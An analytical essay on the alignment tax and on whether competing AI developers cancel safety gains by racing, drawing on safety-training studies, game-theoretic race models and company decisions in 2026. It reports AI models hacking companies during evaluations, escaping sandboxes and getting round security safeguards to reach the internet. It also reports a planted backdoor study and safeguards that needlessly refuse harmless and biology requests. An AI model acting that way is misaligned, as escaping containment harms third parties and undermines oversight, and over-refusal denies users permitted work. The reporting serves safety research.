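Competition makes some forms of the alignment tax harder to accept than others. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* gives the example of training advanced AI to have human values, which would probably take a long time to get right, but be fairly cheap and perform very well once it worked. This approach would suit a world in which AI gradually takes over the economy, since researchers would have time to get it right, but would be a poor choice if developers were racing to finish first.

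Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that only 10 to 15 minutes of safety training on eight processors could greatly reduce a model's performance. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. In one set of examples, each response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. After this training, the model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of 1,000 test questions, down from 60.4%. But its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on a second set of examples instead, with longer reasoning, reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the questions harmfully.

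Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoided most of it on smaller models. Training adjusts a model in many small steps. For each step, the method calculates one direction that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning. The method raised the average safety score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from 44% to 93%, while its score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. A model twice the size gained half a point of general ability. Five other safety methods lowered the smaller model's general ability by between 2 and 6 points.

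Despite its good reasoning scores, the 7-billion-parameter model refused many more harmless requests after the safety training. In tests meant to provoke needless refusals, its refusal rate rose from about 5% to 48%. The rate fell to 22% when Sun and colleagues added harmless examples to the training. The reasoning scores probably come from the version that refused 48%, since its safety scores match those in the main results.

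Developers can also screen a model's conversations without changing the model. Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI systems that Anthropic trains to recognise dangerous requests and answers, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The first paper on them, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that they increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

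A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system that needs less compute. A simple detector reads internal activity that the model has already computed, so this first check adds almost no compute. The detector passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier design of theirs that checked every exchange with the larger classifier, and 3.5% as much as their version of the older system. If the older system still added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add a little under 1%.

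The new system was also harder to defeat. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, but no single trick that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. All the researchers work at Anthropic, so the company is assessing its own product. But the work shows the company reducing a drawback that had limited how widely it could use the safety method.

A safeguard can make a model much less useful to one group of users. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with added safeguards that refuse suspicious requests or send them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reports results from outside testers in 2026. When the testing company Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score hardly changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on graduate-level science questions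 dropped from 93.2% to 55.6%, moving it from second place to 94th. On a test of long tasks, Fable 5 was one percentage point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when testers counted only the tasks it completed itself, and two points behind when they included those the safeguards had sent to the weaker model.

Anthropic accepted this loss of performance to avoid delaying Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because refining the safeguards first would have taken weeks or months. An update in August 2026 reduced the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%, though Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. The loss can also grow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

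These safeguards mostly stop people from misusing a model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to change how the model itself is inclined to act. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. The extra documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% in scenarios the documents did not cover.

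Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit appeared even when Tice and colleagues added them only during the last tenth of this training, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model without starting again. After the usual further training, and with instructions to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

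### Why stronger systems could cost more

A loss of 4 points on a test might make no difference to customers, or it might cause a company to lose its lead, so it is not equivalent to a 4% efficiency gap in Christiano's sense. The studies also measure different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that safety must reduce usefulness.

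More importantly, most of the measurements are about refusing requests. Huang and colleagues give a request for a Spanish swear word as an example of a harmful question. A model could refuse every such question and still have aims that its developers did not intend. Tice and colleagues' scenarios are closer to the problem, but a small model's picking the right answer from two options doesn't show what a far more capable model would do if it had real opportunities to gain power.

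*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes a way to study how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes as models grow. For each kind of failure, it models this effort as a × N^α, where N is the size of the model. The effort grows more slowly than the model if α is below 1 and faster if α is above 1. In a first test on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale found α close to 0 for correcting false answers and about 0.5 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify.

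He also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Training that targeted the known trigger removed the backdoor with no more than 256 examples. General safety training that did not target the trigger failed to remove it in four of the five model sizes. The effort needed to fix a failure that researchers already understand may therefore be a poor guide to the effort needed to deal with one they have not found.

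Tests on small models can also give the wrong trend. Suppose one kind of failure takes 10 × N^0.5 units of effort to correct and another takes 0.1 × N^1.5, where N is the size of the model. At size 1, the second kind accounts for about 1% of the total effort. At size 100, each takes 100 units. At size 10,000, the first takes 1,000 units and the second takes 100,000. Total effort divided by model size therefore falls from 10.1 at size 1 to 2 at size 100, then rises back to 10.1 at size 10,000. Someone who tested only models up to size 100 would conclude that alignment was getting easier relative to model size.

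The trend could also be favourable. Canale cites earlier research in which training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. He does not say which pattern holds for the most capable current systems.

Human oversight could become relatively more expensive even if the safety method doesn't change. Christiano points out that the penalty for involving people grows as AI becomes cheaper, and that efficient systems will eventually have to use almost no human labour. At Chen and colleagues' rates of $4 an hour for an AI agent and $150 for a person, one minute of human checking per hour of agent work would add 63% to the cost. If agents became ten times cheaper, the same minute would add 625%. Developers could avoid this expense by having other AI systems do the checking, if they could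 trust those systems.

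## Do competitors cancel safety gains by taking more risk?

If companies respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation, even a cheap safety method that every company adopts could fail to make anyone safer. Economists and political scientists study this response with game theory. They write down what each competitor wants and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own choice. These models show what would have to be true for a safety gain to vanish, but they cannot forecast what AI companies will do.

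### Skimping on precautions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

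Take the simplest case, in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

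s = µ/(e × n)

disaster risk = 1 − µ/(e × n)

as long as µ is less than e × n. If µ is larger, every team takes full precautions. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% risk of disaster and three teams a 67% risk. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, the risk is zero. (Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own or everyone's capabilities, which is always more dangerous than this case.)

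Technical work could change µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. Full precautions lower a team's score by one unit. Research that halved this penalty would have the same effect as doubling µ, and with three teams and full enmity it would cut the risk from 67% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, but suggest favouring research approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This is close to reducing the alignment tax. In their model, teams never cancel this kind of progress by taking more risk, because they gain less from skimping when precautions lower their score less.

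### How a breakthrough can achieve nothing

Research can also make a given level of performance less dangerous, and competitors may respond very differently to that. Robert Trager and four colleagues study this response with their safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for exploring AI competition, turned into a web app. The group introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government, yet several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

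In the model, each level of safety allows a certain maximum performance. After a breakthrough, a company can make its system safer at the same performance, or increase performance at the same risk. Modeling Cooperation compares this with seat belts and bicycle helmets, where extra risk-taking usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. Competition gives companies another reason to choose performance, since a rival that chooses it will probably win.

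A small invented example, much simpler than Trager's model, shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Two firms choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total. If firm 1 wins, it causes a disaster with probability a × p₁, so a measures how dangerous each unit of performance is. A win without a disaster is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Firm 1's expected payoff is

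U₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − a × p₁)

Firm 1 raises its performance until a little more would gain it nothing, which is where the derivative is zero:

p₂/(p₁ + p₂)² × (1 − a × p₁) − a × p₁/(p₁ + p₂) = 0

The firms are identical, so in the symmetric equilibrium both choose the same p. The condition becomes

(1 − a × p)/(4p) = a/2

1 − a × p = 2 × a × p

a × p = 1/3

The risk of disaster is one third whatever the value of a. If a is 1, each firm chooses a performance of 1/3. If research halves a to 0.5, each firm doubles its performance to 2/3, and the risk stays at one third. The firms cancel the entire gain because only relative performance decides who wins, and the contest is as close as before when both double their performance.

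The example lets performance rise without limit. Modeling Cooperation uses the term "performance boundary" for the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose that performance cannot exceed 1. If research lowers a to 0.2, the firms would prefer a performance of 5/3 but are limited to 1, so the risk falls to 0.2. Once a is below one third, the firms are already at maximum performance, so each further reduction in a lowers the risk.

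Careless firms are more likely to be at the boundary already. Suppose each firm also suffers a loss d if either firm causes a disaster. The same derivation then gives a × p = 1/(3 + 2d), unless the firms reach the boundary first. For example, let d be 0 for careless firms and 1 for careful firms, and suppose research lowers a from 0.3 to 0.2.

| Firms | Performance before | Risk before | Performance after | Risk after |
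|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (d = 0) | 1 | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| Careful (d = 1) | 0.67 | 20% | 1 | 20% |

The research cuts the careless firms' risk by a third, since they were already going as fast as they could. The careful firms were holding back, and they use the whole improvement to go faster. Modeling Cooperation draws the same conclusion from Trager's model, that safety improvements may help most when companies care least about safety. Where companies are somewhat careful, only very large improvements are certain to help.

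This result is a problem for the argument against alignment work, which is supposed to be strongest for careless developers. But it holds only if the careless developer adopts the improvement, so it applies best to methods that require almost nothing extra from the developer. The boundary could also move. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety advance might encourage researchers to develop more powerful technology, in which case companies would cancel part of the gain after all.

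Companies also have no reason to take more risk after an improvement that doesn't make extra performance any safer. Suppose the systems in the example have a separate flaw that causes a disaster 30% of the time, however powerful they are. The flaw multiplies each company's payoff by 0.7 at every level of performance, so its best choice is the same with or without the flaw. With the flaw, the total risk is 1 − 0.7 × 2/3, or 53%. Fixing the flaw lowers the total risk to 33%.

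### Hostile states and laggards

States differ from companies in how much they fear a rival's victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing to use a risky technology first. Their technical knowledge grows by chance, so the state behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use the most capable version it can build, or use a less capable version that it understands better. More capable versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

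Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can increase total risk, because it can lead states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. Once the technology is safe enough, though, further improvements always reduce the risk. More hostile states reach this point sooner.

A change to Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows how competitors can cancel safety gains by taking more risk. In the changed model, a winner with safety level s causes a disaster with probability b × (1 − s), and research lowers b from its original value of 1. A lower b makes skimping on precautions less dangerous, while full precautions remain as safe as before. In equilibrium, the risk is 1 − b × µ/(e × n), which rises as b falls until the teams have dropped every precaution. From then on, the risk equals b. The results for two teams and µ = 1 are as follows.

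| Danger of skimping (b) | Risk with full enmity (e = 1) | Risk with half the enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

Very hostile teams start to benefit once b falls below two thirds. Less hostile teams start with full precautions and give them up as skimping becomes less dangerous. For them, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from zero to 50%, and even at 0.2 they are worse off than without the research.

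Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk is very unlikely to increase in practice. In Trager's model, it increases only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule determines the winner. The numbers in the table depend on similar assumptions. They also exclude improvements to full precautions, which are already perfectly safe in this race.

How much risk a state takes also depends on its position in the race. Stafford and colleagues compare states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are level may not want to risk getting caught cheating. But a runner who is a little behind might win, though only by cutting a corner. A hostile and fairly capable laggard is therefore dangerous, and catching up with the leader makes it less so. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to win even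 by cutting corners, catching up raises the risk. In the behavioural experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices also depended more on how the race was going than on the level of risk.

Technical work is therefore most likely to reduce risk among bitter rivals, although they are also the most dangerous. In this model, greater enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

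### When computing power gets cheaper

Competitors may also respond to cheaper resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Safety depends on the computing power a developer gives it and on how powerful its system is:

p = B × (performance computing)^β

s = A × (safety computing)^α × p^(−θ)

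Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises, so a large θ means a large alignment tax.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing power by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the original odds are 4 to 1, a 20% risk. With θ = 0.5, four times as much computing power improves the odds to about 5.7 to 1, a 15% risk. With θ = 1.5, it worsens them to about 2.8 to 1, a 26% risk. Jensen and colleagues show that the same condition holds in equilibrium for two identical developers, whom cheaper computing power makes less safe if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

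Computing power gets cheaper whether or not anyone works on safety. If technical work could lower θ enough, or raise α by making safety research use computing power better, the falling price would start to make competitors safer. The benefit of that work would then grow over time, even without an agreement between developers. But the formula is not evidence that research will make that much progress, and Jensen and colleagues think a steep tradeoff between safety and performance is more likely.

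*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also considers what happens if a government or a cloud provider subsidises computing power. A large enough subsidy lets a single developer win the race while being as safe as the subsidiser wants. Smaller subsidies are less reliable. Helping a developer that is much more aware than its rival of how hard safety is to achieve usually reduces the risk, but helping one that is only somewhat more aware often increases it. When developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, the paper often finds it better to subsidise the less worried one, because the more worried one will not compromise as much on safety to keep up.

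### How much of the gain do racing labs give back?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three AI labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, gives 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, but finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

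Three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months, and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the research share best for all three together, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months, and face a probability of about 6%. Most of the difference comes from the prize. Without it, each lab would still ignore part of the danger it creates for the others, but would put in 0.33% and face a 12% probability.

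Gan then requires every lab to spend more on safety.

| Safety share imposed on every lab | Research share of racing labs | Catastrophe probability in the race | Catastrophe probability under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs respond by racing harder, as risk compensation predicts, but they are still considerably safer. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% removes 21.4 percentage points of risk in the race and 1.7 points under the common rule. Both reductions are a little under 30% of the original risk, and the one in the race is larger in percentage points because the original risk there is much higher.

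But imposing a safety share on every lab is a form of coordination, so the table doesn't show what happens when nobody cooperates. Gan's calculations for more productive safety research are closer to that case. If better methods let the same effort produce 25% more safety knowledge and the labs kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls to 66%. Under a common rule on speed, the same improvement lowers the probability only from 5.8% to 4.9%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, racing labs lose between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by speeding up.

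This is the best available estimate of how much risk compensation might offset safety gains, but it comes from a single-author working paper and depends on illustrative inputs. Gan used AI software to help derive the algebra and write the code. The 18 months, the 75% probability and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. The same example puts the probability at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses the 40% figure to work out how productive safety research is. He acknowledges that all of these inputs are judgements. He also chooses the 50% research share in advance, then calculates how valuable a head start must be to make labs race that fast.

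These results depend on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a shared rule on speed lowers it to 3.8%, so cooperation removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, labs don't choose the 50% share, whatever the value of a head start.

In Gan's model, labs also cannot cut their safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing developers to make such cuts, which could cancel much more than a third of the safety gain. Gan fixes the share of computing power used for safety because labs in his model earn nothing from customers, so they would otherwise move the computing power that serves customers into safety. A real company needs its customers, so it would face a harder choice.

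Gan applies his results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits could lower the risk if they led labs to do more or better safety research. He also thinks a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold. If one lab alone kept to the cooperative research share, its rivals would cut their own share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule achieves.

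### Can the danger itself slow a race?

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speeds at any moment, choosing anything between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, much like Carlsmith's safety range, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time.

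A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. Three kinds of outcome are possible:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to the threshold are equilibria.
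- If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the middle range, much depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries deciding whether to rush.

Technical work can make firms more or less likely to race. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and any firm above the threshold faces a hazard of 0.9. Firms could then either race or keep to a safe pace in equilibrium. If faster safety research raises g to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium, because firms give up less growth by keeping to a threshold that rises quickly. If research instead leaves g at 0.5 and halves the hazard to 0.45, the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Firms then can't sustain a safe pace, so they race.

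So research that lets developers build more powerful systems safely, as a better training method might, encourages restraint. Research that makes it less deadly to go beyond the safe limit encourages racing, and a safeguard that contains the damage from a misaligned system might have this effect. Many projects would do some of both.

Fudenberg and Koh's safe equilibrium is possible only if safety does not start too far behind. Otherwise, the leader races forever. Even very fast safety progress does not always rule out racing, and a safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models. In their model, the safety threshold also rises on its own, so firms never decide whether to pay for safety research or use the results.

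*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, so the risk appears in all of their payoffs and cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy. Even the prospect of a terrible catastrophe does not delay them. If that is right, there is little reason to fear risk compensation, because competitors would not deploy sooner if research made a catastrophe less severe.

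*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests that the number of firms matters. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for them up to a critical number of firms. Above that number the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

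In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they have room for both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Better safety methods are a little like extra resources, since a firm can reach the same level of safety with less effort and put the rest into speed. If firms treat them that way, this result is a reason to expect firms to offset more of the safety gains when there are many competitors. But better methods also change how much safety each unit of effort produces, so the result for resources may not apply to them.

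### Which results survive a change of assumptions?

In the two-firm example, the firms no longer cancel the whole safety gain if performance costs money. If each unit of performance costs a firm c, whether or not it wins, the equilibrium risk is a/(3a + 4c) instead of 1/3. With c = 0.25, halving a from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. The risk would have fallen to 12.5% if the firms had kept to their old performance, so they cancel 60% of the gain. Changing how steeply risk rises with performance doesn't prevent complete cancellation. If performance is free and the risk is a × p² instead of a × p, the equilibrium risk is one fifth, and halving a still doesn't lower it.

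The size of the offset therefore depends on things nobody has measured for AI companies, such as how much extra performance costs them and how much a small lead is worth. Gan's estimate of about 30% and the 60% in this example both fit what is known.

Safety improvements reduce risk much more reliably when competitors are already going as fast as they can. These competitors cannot trade the improvement for more speed, so the benefit doesn't depend on how much they want to win or what rule decides the winner. An improvement that makes the systems they actually build less dangerous will lower the risk, provided that they use it and do not cut back on other safety measures to compensate.

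In most of the models, races are also more dangerous when winning matters more to the competitors. More competitors usually add to the danger too. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know their own capability but not their rivals', adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than skimping on safety. In Gan's model, each lab can slow down as more labs join if every additional lab brings its own danger, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

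The models' results differ most when competitors are holding back because they fear a disaster. Safety research can give them less reason to hold back, and in some versions they end up in more danger than before. Risk compensation is therefore a more serious objection to technical work under partial cooperation than in an all-out race, where competitors are barely holding back anyway.

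## What have AI developers done with safety work under competition?

Competitors can cancel the benefit of a safety improvement by taking more risk only if they adopt the improvement. The second premise of the argument against alignment work is that they will not adopt it. A behavioural experiment gives some evidence about how people act when safety slows them down in a race, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 gives more.

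### An artificial race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step. Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and immediately earned them more points, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied shared the prize.

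Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk depended on the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules make a tiny lead extremely valuable. Races under them last nine rounds on average. The table shows the points a player could expect from a race of that length and how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

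| Maximum risk of a setback | Both players always Safe | Both players always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe lose nearly everything. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can raise their expected earnings from 59 to 99 points by choosing Unsafe just once, because half a step is enough to win the whole prize.

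The 338 people in the analysis chose Unsafe in 58% of 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people who accepted bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. But the group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often.

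The best predictor was the rival's last move. Among participants who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to 65%. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In their planned regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of what looks like retaliation may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs.

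The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. This effect was just significant (p = 0.048) in the full model, which included each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when that choice was left out. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title claims more than these results support.

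These results are hard to apply to companies because the prize was £2 and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that real races last much longer and involve many competitors, regulators, public signals and reputations to protect.

The experiment also gave players no safety method to adopt. Choosing the safe option always meant giving up a third of the available speed, so the choices measure willingness to accept a very large alignment tax. Players still chose it 42% of the time. The experiment did not test what they would have done if safety had reduced their speed by only 1%, which matters most for judging methods that slow development very little.

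### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that take competition into account. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

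These changes are good evidence that competition weakens capability restraint, and therefore makes research less useful if its value depends on a developer stopping. They provide little evidence that companies will ignore other safety research, since neither company said it would give up a training method, an audit or a safeguard because a rival had none.

A second kind of evidence for the premise is that companies have used safety methods carelessly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of disclosures from the summer of 2026:

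- In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier.
- Later that month, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- In August, Meta said that a mistake in setting up a cybersecurity test had given its Muse model access to the internet, and that the model had hacked another company.
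- In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It did so after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Several of these break-ins happened while the companies were running danger evaluations, which one would expect them to skip under the premise, but they failed to contain the models. The AI commentator thezvi adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that this came to light only after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies' behaviour resembles that of Shlegeris's "rushed reasonable developer". The incidents do not establish that competition was the cause, however, since a company with no rivals could also set up a test badly.

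*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats the prediction that a race will take time and resources away from alignment research, arguing mainly from competitors' incentives. In the second half of 2026, at least two leading companies announced that they were moving resources towards safety.

### Safety methods in everyday use

Rival companies already use safety methods in the products they sell, which is the simplest evidence against the premise that alignment work is useless without cooperation. For example, Anthropic accepted a visible loss of quality in science from the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, even though it was competing for customers when it launched the model.

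Anthropic chose that loss over a delay, so competition seems to have influenced which form of the alignment tax it accepted. It was least willing to lose time, as one would expect in a race. A company also has commercial and legal reasons to prevent misuse, even if it never thinks about misaligned AI.

Competitors have also applied safety research to each other's systems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models for alignment. The paper also describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum funds independent safety research, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information, although few details of how they do so are public.

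### Pauses and a shelved release

The decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made between August and November 2026 are a harder test than adopting a classifier, which a company can do without stopping anything, because each decision involved holding something back.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic took a smaller step the same month. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

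In September, OpenAI again paused training, along with evaluation, of its most capable models. It did so after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify. It added that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

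At the end of September, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Of these decisions, this one is the most direct counterexample to premise 2. Danger evaluations are the kind of work that should lose most of its value in a race, yet a company in fierce competition withheld a finished or nearly finished product because researchers had found a problem with it.

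Technical findings prompted OpenAI's decisions to different degrees. Its staff had warned about GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. The two training pauses followed failures, so the shock of seeing a model evade its controls prompted them more than research that predicts danger did. But someone still has to do the technical safety work of finding out what a model did and why before a company can decide how to respond.

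Anthropic made its largest delay without such a failure. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted the next generation of models to meet a higher standard of alignment and safety than it had so far reached. Lotz reports that he also said neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision.

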